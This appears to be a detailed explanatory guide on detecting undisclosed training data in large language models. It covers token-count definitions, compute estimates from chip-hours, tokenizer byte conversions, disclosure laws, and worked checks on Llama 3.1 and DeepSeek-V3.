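# How to detect undisclosed additional training data in large language models

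## What a training token count is and why it might be understated

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and many publish how many tokens they used. Each model has a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, so the same page can yield different counts for different models. One token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model card (documentation page) for Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B*, a South Korean model, lists about 12 trillion training tokens, or some 9 trillion words. Outsiders usually cannot check such a number.

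The network consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the long first phase, the model predicts each token in the collection from the tokens before it, and after every batch of text an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Loss is the average penalty for these predictions, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then fine-tunes it on example conversations and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers and outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring.

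The training token count, written D, is the number of tokens the model processed in training, counting every repeat. A developer who passes a 5-trillion-token collection through the model three times has trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The reported count is the number the developer states, and unreported tokens are those not included in that count, for any reason.

### From tokens to compute

Together with the number of parameters, N, the token count determines roughly how much arithmetic a training run needs. The usual approximation for training compute is C = 6ND. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the formula to a Llama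 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

If the true count were 18 trillion, the compute would be 8.6 × 10²³. With N fixed, 20% more tokens means 20% more compute. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active per token.

The multiplier is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, puts it between 5 and 8 depending on the architecture, with 6 as the default for models of the GPT and Llama type. This uncertainty is larger than many plausible omissions, so the formula works better for comparing two similar models than for detecting a 10% gap in one model.

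### Why more tokens help, and why large counts are ordinary

A model of fixed size improves with more text because the text covers more words, facts and constructions, and because repeated examples make real patterns easier to distinguish from chance. The model learns common patterns early, so after a few trillion tokens it already predicts most new text well and learns much only from rarer material. A fixed number of parameters can also store only a limited amount of information. In the loss formula that Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* re-examines, the part of the loss that depends on the token count D therefore shrinks toward zero while the rest stays constant.

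Meta reported that its Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*. On such a curve, each doubling of the data produces the same gain, so going from 7.5 to 15 trillion tokens improves the model as much as going from 1 to 2 trillion. This makes unreported tokens harder to detect. A developer who reported 15 trillion tokens but used 16.5 trillion would get only about a seventh of the gain from a doubling.

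A model's size is also a poor guide to how many tokens its developer used. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and they trained a model called Chinchilla at that ratio. Their calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to produce one token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs nearly nine times as much compute per token as an 8-billion-parameter one. A developer who expects heavy use therefore does better to train a smaller model on far more tokens. A commenter in *65T tokens doesn’t get you to 1e26 FLOP with 100B active params?* describes the resulting loss in effective compute as relatively minor.

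Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers models from Chinchilla to 2025 in its table *Training tokens per parameter*, and *ÜberWeb* adds some smaller ones.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Reported tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | Epoch AI |
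| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 24 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 | 28 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 225 | *ÜberWeb* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,200 | 1,060 | *ÜberWeb* |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 23,900 | 1,200 | *ÜberWeb* |

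Larger models have high counts too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted at Inkling's release that Thinking Machines Lab had trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so that is about 1,100 tokens per active parameter. Ratios of tokens to parameters range from 20 to more than 20,000, so an outsider cannot use a model's size to show that a count of 15 trillion is suspiciously low or that 20 trillion is too high.

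### Who gains from a low count

One reason a developer might understate its token count is to look efficient. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the reported training cost of roughly $6 million set off an intense debate about whether China had found a better way to build AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US agencies stated in September 2026 that the widely cited $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The dispute is about money and not directly about DeepSeek's token count, but a token count can likewise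 be accurate for the training run it describes and still leave out data on which the result depended.

Developers may also understate the token count to avoid legal duties, since some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Compute rises in proportion to the number of training tokens, so reporting fewer tokens can make a model appear to fall below the threshold. This reason applies only to developers near a threshold.

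A developer may also want to hide some of its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer whose data breaks terms of service or regulatory rules, and who therefore claims to have used a different dataset. They assume that such a developer will lie only when the chance of getting caught is small. Leaving the forbidden data out of both the description and the total would understate the count. The developer could also report the correct total but describe the forbidden data as something else, which no test of the count would detect.

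Some developers instead benefit from exaggerating their own work. A company that wants credit for training a model from scratch may hide that it started from someone else's weights. It then overstates its own effort while understating the total number of tokens used to train the finished model.

### How a count can be wrong without deceit

Many discrepancies have mundane explanations. In *About the number of training tokens*, the user Enigrand asked NVIDIA why a model's name contained "3t" when the paper described 3.5 trillion tokens. An NVIDIA employee confirmed the larger figure and said the company had shortened it for the name, which understated the count by half a trillion tokens. In *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a user pointed out that the total of one table in an open model's data documentation did not match the sum of its rows, and that another table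 appeared to come from a different model's page.

Continued training causes larger gaps between the reported count and the total. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by taking a Qwen2.5 model already trained on 18 trillion tokens and training it on another 5.5 trillion, for a total of about 23 trillion (Willison, 2024). Both numbers are public and correct, but a reader who takes 5.5 trillion for the whole count misses more than three-quarters of it. Readers can also mistake the size of a dataset for the number of tokens processed. In its notes on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion of the 9 trillion tokens was new data or a partial second pass. Alibaba describes the Qwen2.5 dataset as "up to 18 trillion tokens", so some models in the family may have had fewer.

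Disclosure standards can also leave the token count imprecise. Under the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they publish, developers are asked to report training compute to one significant figure, according to the guidance reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026). A developer who truthfully reports 1 × 10²⁵ operations may have used anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10²⁵, and for a model of known size the token count is uncertain by the same proportion. Other developers give no token count, so there is no claim to test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) codes what 40 technical reports on open models disclose. Three of eight reports from 2020 to 2022 gave a token count.

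### What an observer can have in hand

How thoroughly an outsider can check a token count depends mostly on access. Published documents alone allow some arithmetic. Upstage's model card, for example, lists 12 trillion tokens and 2 million GPU hours on a named chip, so an observer can check whether the two figures are consistent.

An observer with query access can send prompts to a model and read the answers, which is enough to run benchmarks and compare the scores with what the stated compute would predict. The observer can also look for memorized passages or for benchmark questions that were in the training data. Some services also return token probabilities, and if they do so for text the observer supplies, the observer can calculate the loss on that text. The main weakness of query access is that the developers of closed models often keep the parameter count N secret too, which leaves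 C = 6ND with more than one unknown. To get around this, the database *Compute-intensive models* estimates the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra from its benchmark scores and guesses about the hardware. Bojie Li proposed inferring a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it gets right, but conceded in the discussion under *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the work had come out prematurely. Choi and colleagues add that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from this kind of audit.

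With open weights, which anyone can download, an observer knows N exactly, can measure loss on any text, and can run membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. The weights may also carry traces of how long training lasted, and comparing them with the weights of other models can expose an undeclared starting model. Most releases also include the tokenizer. Its vocabulary reflects the text the developer built it from, because the standard method merges the most frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens first. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) uses the vocabulary to estimate how common particular tokens were in that text. These estimates are proportions, so they can't show whether the text contained 5 trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

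A few developers also release intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With these, an observer can follow the loss over the whole run and look for jumps that the stated data does not explain. Checkpoints may also preserve evidence that is missing from the final weights. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) took checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B and trained them on benchmark questions, showing each question four times, which raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After ordinary pretraining continued for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Someone examining only the final model could easily conclude that it had never seen the questions.

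The most direct way to count training tokens is from the developer's own records. *Hugging Carbon* describes multiplying the number of training steps by the number of devices, sequences per device and tokens per sequence, with a further factor if devices process several batches before each update. A run of 900,000 steps on 1,024 devices, each handling four sequences of 4,096 tokens, comes to 15.1 trillion tokens. Because records can be false, Choi and colleagues propose that developers give their data, code and checkpoints to a trusted verifier, who tests whether they match. This can add as little as 1.3% to the original training compute.

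### Public cases

As of early December 2026, searches turn up no public case in which outsiders used inference to show that a developer's stated token count was false. The nearest confirmed case concerns a model's origin. In June 2026 the company behind a model called Nex-N2-Pro examined Rio 3.5 Open 397B, which the city government of Rio de Janeiro had presented as a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Nex reported that the released weights were almost exactly a weighted average, about 0.6 parts Nex-N2-Pro to 0.4 parts Qwen. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) judged this evidence strong without repeating the calculation. The city's developers then rewrote their model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, which now acknowledges the merge and says a final, further-trained version was missing because of an incorrect upload. Nobody had disputed a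 token count, and it is unclear what the count should be for a merged model, since its weights carry the training of both parents.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was more directly about the amount of training, but its outcome was less clear. In July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI published an analysis that found an "extraordinary correlation" between the model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis also raised the possibility that Huawei had made false claims about its investment in training, according to Pakistan Today's *Huawei denies claims that its Pangu Pro Moe model copied Alibaba’s Qwen*. Huawei replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder reported.

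An outsider's inference has also led to a false accusation against a developer. On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, the head of the company PsionicAI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in certain sections of the LayerNorm parameters, a small group of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. Upstage's chief executive answered that these parameters look alike in almost any two such models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. On January 2, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 more watched online, according to Digital Today. Ko apologized the next day and admitted publicizing the claim before checking it further.

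## Establishing what the developer's count covers

Before testing a token count, an observer must work out what the developer counted. "Trained on 15 trillion tokens" can refer to the size of a text collection or to the number of tokens the model processed, and the figure may leave out every stage after the main pretraining run. An observer who picks the wrong meaning can wrongly conclude that an accurate count is false.

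To be testable, a claim must specify which released weights it describes, which tokenizer was used for the count, whether repeats count, which stages of training it covers and what weights training started from. For example, a developer might state that the released chat model started from random weights and processed 15 trillion tokens from the first step of pretraining to the last step of fine-tuning, counted with the model's own tokenizer and including every repeat. If the developer leaves any of these details out, the observer can calculate the total under each reasonable reading and test the highest one, because evidence that contradicts only a lower total does not show that the developer's statement was false.

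These readings can differ noticeably even for a developer that publishes almost everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters, with about 24 billion active per token. The team pretrained this model on 15.1 trillion tokens, continued training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and then fine-tuned it on 330 billion. One could fairly say it was trained on 15.1, 17.0 or 17.3 trillion tokens, and the last figure is 15% above the first.

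Even the 17.3 trillion figure excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text itself and training favors the attempts that score well. A developer could count all the generated text, only the part used to update the weights, or neither. The K2 Team also trained five specialist versions separately, each starting from the same checkpoint, and merged their weights, so no single sequence of tokens led to the final model.

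The clearest disclosures give the number of training steps and the batch size, which is the number of tokens per step. The K2 Team reports 450,000 pretraining steps of about 33.6 million tokens each for its largest model. The number of steps alone doesn't determine how many tokens a model processed. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models that each processed about 10.5 trillion tokens, one in 3.5 million steps and the other in 2 million.

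A count based on final step numbers leaves out training that the developer discarded. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so it could go back if the loss suddenly rose. Going back 250 steps on the largest model discards the training on about 8.4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the run. The discarded training uses compute but doesn't affect the final weights.

### Unique text and repeated passes

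An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes small models trained for four epochs on a 2.5-billion-token dataset, for a total of 10 billion tokens.

A dataset can also contain more tokens than the run trains on. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists datasets totaling about 499 billion tokens, but training used only 300 billion. Training went through the Wikipedia portion 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. Large modern runs often fall between these cases. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a 500-billion-token run that used about 380 billion unique tokens, an average of 1.3 passes.

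*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the pretraining collection for DeepSeek's latest models holds "more than 32T tokens", and that the company trained the smaller Flash model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger Pro model on 33 trillion. Because "more than" sets no upper limit, a reader cannot tell whether the Pro model saw some of the text twice.

### Stages after the main run

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model still predicts the next token, but on more carefully chosen data, and the developer often lengthens the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Developers differ on whether they include this stage in the pretraining count. DeepSeek's count of 33 trillion tokens covers a run in which training sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead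 lists 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining separately from 290 billion for two context extensions and 280 billion for a reasoning stage. The later stages add about 3% to the 17.5 trillion.

The omission can be much larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the token counts for each training stage of two open model families. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages, so a count that stopped after the first stage would miss 29% of the total. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage and 150 billion in later stages, so the same count would miss only 2.5%.

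The amount of fine-tuning data varies as much. The OLMo 3 family's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in earlier training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes 1.2 trillion tokens of mid-training on reasoning followed by 660 billion tokens of fine-tuning. Together, those two stages used more tokens than Chinchilla's entire training run. Some post-training figures count only unique tokens. SmolLM3's figure of 37.5 billion is one of these, so the number processed was higher if its developers made more than one pass over the data.

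### Synthetic text, images and distillation

Synthetic text is text that another model wrote or rewrote. It enters training like any other text, so it belongs in D, but a developer that describes only what it collected from the web and books could leave it out. The amounts can be very large. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, and four of its models share a pretraining collection of 22 trillion tokens.

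Images complicate the count because the developer of a multimodal model chooses how finely to divide each image into tokens or similar units. Some counts, such as the 45 trillion for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, combine text, images, audio and video. Without a breakdown, an observer cannot tell how much text the model was trained on, and any test based on text will measure only part of the total. If the developer counted only the text used to train a multimodal model, the observer will find that the run used more compute than the count implies.

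A distilled model can also benefit from its teacher's training, which a count of the model's own tokens doesn't include. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model that learned from a teacher model called Muse Spark. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. Muse Glimmer's developers also recorded the teacher's scores for its 256 most likely next tokens and trained the small model to match them, so each token of text carried more information. An observer who compared such a model with others at the same token count, and ignored the teacher, could wrongly infer that the developer had left some training data out of the count.

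### Tokens from a starting model

A developer that starts from an existing model inherits all of that model's training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that its developers started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued pretraining it on a mixture dominated by code before starting reinforcement learning. As with Qwen2.5-Coder, a reader who knows the starting model can add its training tokens to the new ones.

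The observer cannot calculate that sum if the developer does not name the starting model. The observer therefore needs an explicit statement that no earlier model was involved for any claim about training from random weights.

### Converting two counts to bytes

Token counts from different tokenizers are in different units. Bytes are a common unit, because a text file has the same number of bytes whatever the tokenizer. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three.

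In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran three tokenizers over 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages. Their measurements let us compare two hypothetical models. Model A uses the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and its developer reports 15.5 trillion training tokens. Model B uses the tokenizer of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, and its developer reports 15 trillion. Suppose both developers used the mixture in this table.

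| Text | Share of bytes | Bytes per token, Qwen3.8 | Bytes per token, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 60% | 4.43 | 4.68 |
| Chinese web pages | 20% | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| Code | 20% | 3.47 | 3.77 |
| Whole mixture | 100% | 4.19 | 4.43 |

The figure for the whole mixture comes from dividing each share by its bytes per token, adding the results to get tokens per byte, and taking the inverse. For Qwen3.8 this is

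1 ÷ (0.60/4.43 + 0.20/4.37 + 0.20/3.47) = 4.19 bytes per token.

Model A was therefore trained on about 64.9 trillion bytes of text (15.5 trillion tokens × 4.19 bytes per token), and Model B on about 66.5 trillion (15 trillion × 4.43). Model B has the lower token count but was trained on about 2.3% more text.

The result depends heavily on the languages in the mixture. If Vietnamese replaces Chinese in the same mixture, Model A's total becomes 66.2 trillion bytes and Model B's drops to 56.9 trillion, because the MiniMax tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for Vietnamese. Model A would then have seen 16% more text than Model B. Developers rarely publish an exact mixture, so an observer should repeat the calculation for several plausible ones and include the spread in the uncertainty.

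Developers can make tokenizers more compact still. The Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) has some tokens that span several words, and its developers trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokenizer. They calculate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Their count is therefore at least a sixth lower, even though it covers the same text.

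### Reported counts from GPT-3 to late 2026

The table gives reported counts for large or well-documented runs. N is the number of active parameters, and D includes mid-training where the developer's figures allow it. The rows for GPT-3, Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Apertus follow reports by OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai and a group of Swiss public research institutions, respectively. The Kimi K2 row follows *Kimi K2* (2025). The token count for DeepSeek-V3 comes from *K2-Horizon* and the one for Qwen3 from Zhang and colleagues, both later papers that cite the developers' reports.

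| Date | Model | N | D (tokens) | D/N | What D covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | Pretraining |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | Pretraining |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | Pretraining |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | Pretraining |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | Pretraining |
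| July 2025 | SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | With mid-training |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 720 | With mid-training |
| Sept 2025 | Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | Pretraining |
| Nov 2025 | OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 | With mid-training |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | With context extension |
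| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | With context extension |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 104 billion | None on model card | – | – |
| Oct 2026 | LLM-jp-4 8B | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,310 | Pretraining, two phases |
| Nov 2026 | K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 720 | With mid-training |
| Nov 2026 | AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 3 billion | 18.1 trillion | 6,000 | With extension and reasoning |
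| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | None stated | – | – |
| 2026 | MiniCPM5-2B | 2 billion | None stated | – | – |

Reported token counts rose about fifty-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. Since then they have ranged from 6 to 36 trillion without a steady increase, so a model's release date does not show what its count should be. Some recent models have no public count. Zhang and colleagues found none for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B, so they used Qwen3's 36 trillion as a rough scale for Qwen3.8. Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* gives the model's active and total parameters, number of layers and vocabulary size, but no token count.

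*The novelty exposed*, a November 2026 review of 40 technical reports, found that 29 give the number of pretraining tokens but only 12 give the compute. One report gives both, along with a data mixture complete enough to rebuild. Token counts have become normal in this sample, appearing in 11 of the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026. But without the compute figure, outsiders lack the simplest independent check on the count.

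The review probably makes disclosure look more common than it is. Its author, Bahaeddin Türkoğlu, sampled only models whose documentation in a widely used software library links to a paper, which excluded 80 of 171 model designs. Two language models assessed the reports, and a third resolved the cases where they differed. No person has checked the results yet. The first two models agreed in 93% of cases on whether a report gave a token count, but in only 75% on the data mixture.

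### What the law requires

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data before releasing a system to Californians. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the number of data points in the datasets. Developers may give this number as a range, or as an estimate for datasets that keep changing. They could also count documents or images as data points instead of tokens. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and to companies of any size.

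The first disclosures give outsiders little to test. OpenAI's summary groups data from across its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, so outsiders cannot tie any quantity in it to one model. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls early compliance "broad and vague at best" and points out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to disclose little.

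AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. A legislative committee analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. xAI has challenged the disclosure law, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI, and the Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on November 18. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remained in effect. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would leave the constitutional questions open.

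The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content from providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's template of July 2025 covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but it lets providers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A developer that reported 15 trillion tokens but used 30 trillion would choose the same range for either figure. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers the number of data points and the compute used, but providers give this to the authorities on request and do not have to publish it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this documentation requirement. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have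 until August 2027 to comply.

Compute thresholds determine which further duties apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10²³ operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

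A modest difference in tokens can move a model across one of these lines. With the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the usual approximation gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. About 1 trillion more tokens, or 3%, would bring the result to the threshold. This is no evidence that DeepSeek understated anything, because the multiplier of 6 is itself uncertain by more than 3%. The Act's recitals also count compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, neither of which appears in this calculation. For Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the same formula reaches 10²⁵ at about 16 trillion tokens.

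### Four explanations for a gap

If a developer reports training a model on 15 trillion tokens but it performs like one trained on 20 trillion, there are four main explanations. A test is useful only if its result would be more likely under one of them than under the others.

An honest difference in counting can explain a gap of this size. If the developer used a tokenizer as compact as Motif's, 15 trillion of its tokens could correspond to 18 trillion under another tokenizer. If the count also left out later training stages as large as those of the largest K2-Horizon model, the total would be about 20.7 trillion. An observer can often rule out this explanation without running the model, by reading the documents closely, measuring the tokenizer and asking the developer what the number includes.

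The developer may instead have trained on more general text than it reported. Extra web pages and books in the usual proportions should improve the model's predictions on most kinds of ordinary text and raise many benchmark scores slightly. The extra training also uses chips and time in proportion to the extra tokens. The model learns little from each additional token after the first few trillion, so even a small improvement would require a large number of unreported tokens.

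More targeted text can produce a large improvement with very few tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* tested training data made from records of code edits, using a benchmark in which models reconstruct files from their edit histories. In a controlled comparison with 10 billion training tokens, less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token run, this data raised the share of files the model rebuilt exactly from about 1% to 30%. An observer who converted that gain into an equivalent amount of general text would greatly overestimate how many tokens the developer had left out of its count. Targeted text should improve related tasks far more than unrelated ones, and should barely change the loss on ordinary text.

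Finally, the developer may have started from someone else's model without declaring it. The model would then show the broad knowledge of a longer run, as it would if it had been trained on more general text, but the developer's own use of chips, time and electricity could exactly match the reported 15 trillion tokens. Evidence for this explanation has to come from similarities to a particular earlier model, especially in the weights. Similar answers alone are weaker evidence, because a model trained from random weights on another model's outputs can also resemble it.

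## Checking the count against chips, time and compute

Every extra token takes extra arithmetic, and a chip can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in an hour. An observer who knows how many chip-hours went into a model can therefore calculate the most tokens it could have processed:

D ≤ (H × 3,600 × P × U) ÷ 6N

H is the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to chip-seconds. P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilization, the share of that peak the training run achieved. The numerator is the number of operations the chips performed, and 6N is roughly the number required per token.

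The observer can also put the reported token count into the formula and solve for utilization. If the result is close to the best that engineers achieve, the chips could not have processed many more tokens than reported. A low result may mean that the count omits many tokens, or only that the chips ran slowly.

### Where the inputs come from

Some model cards give chip-hours. Otherwise, the observer can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run. Developers don't always specify whether the hours include failed attempts, preliminary experiments or post-training. If the hours include any of these, fewer were available for training on the tokens in the count.

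Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers (BF16) and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers (FP8). Guessing the wrong format therefore doubles or halves the ceiling. Datasheets can also mislead, because some list doubled figures that apply only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

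Utilization is usually the least certain input. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%. With well-tuned software, H100s in NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* achieved 750 to 780 trillion operations per second each, or 38–39% of the FP8 peak, when training models with 5 to 175 billion parameters. Those tests ran on 8 to 128 chips, though, and a run on thousands of chips loses more time to communication and breakdowns.

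The last input, 6N, leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in its context. NVIDIA's operation count for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, is 9% higher than 6N per token. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it is 20% higher. Some developers also save memory by repeating the prediction step, which raises the total to about 8N. Ignoring this extra work makes the ceiling too high, so the observer will not rule out a token count that was possible.

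### Llama 3.1

Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces the model card on which Meta lists H100-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Meta trained them in BF16 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 15.6 trillion for the largest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the implied utilization is

(6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹²) ÷ (1.46 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 14%.

The table repeats the calculation for the other two sizes. The last two columns show how many tokens the same hours would cover at the largest model's utilization and at 50%, the top of Epoch AI's typical range.

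| Model | H100-hours | Reported tokens | Implied utilization | Tokens at 34.5% | Tokens at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 15 trillion | 13.9% | 37 trillion | 54 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 15 trillion | 25.3% | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 15.6 trillion | 34.5% | 15.6 trillion | 23 trillion |

If the 8B model had trained at the 405B model's utilization, its GPU hours would have been enough to process about 2.5 times its reported tokens. Including the extra computation for context lowers this to about 2.3 times.

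Small models can be trained much faster than this. In an example from NVIDIA, eight H100s train the same 8B model in FP8 at 94,466 tokens per second. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 350,000 chip-hours, less than a quarter of what Meta reported. Training in BF16 might take twice as long, which would still be less than half the reported hours.

None of this shows that Meta left tokens out. A developer in a hurry may spread a small model over so many chips that each has too little to do, and the hours may include interruptions and repeated work. For the 405B model, Meta's technical report gives utilization of about 40% in the main phase of pretraining, compared with 34.5% across all the hours on the model card, which suggests how much such losses can matter.

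In other models, distillation can lower the implied utilization. If an 8-billion-parameter model learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher that runs alongside it, the teacher adds about 140 billion operations per token to the student's 48 billion. The chips then do almost four times as much computation for the same number of tokens.

The observer should take the hours from the developer's own model card where possible. The technology site Notebookcheck attributed 39.3 million hours to the 405B model, but that is the total for all three model sizes. Using that figure lowers the implied utilization to 27% and makes it look as if the run had room for about 27% more tokens than it really had.

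### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in these formats. The implied compute is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 35% of what the chips could have done in BF16, about the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, where the peak is twice as high, so utilization was only 17%. If DeepSeek had reached 35% of the FP8 peak, it could have trained on about 30 trillion tokens in the same number of hours.

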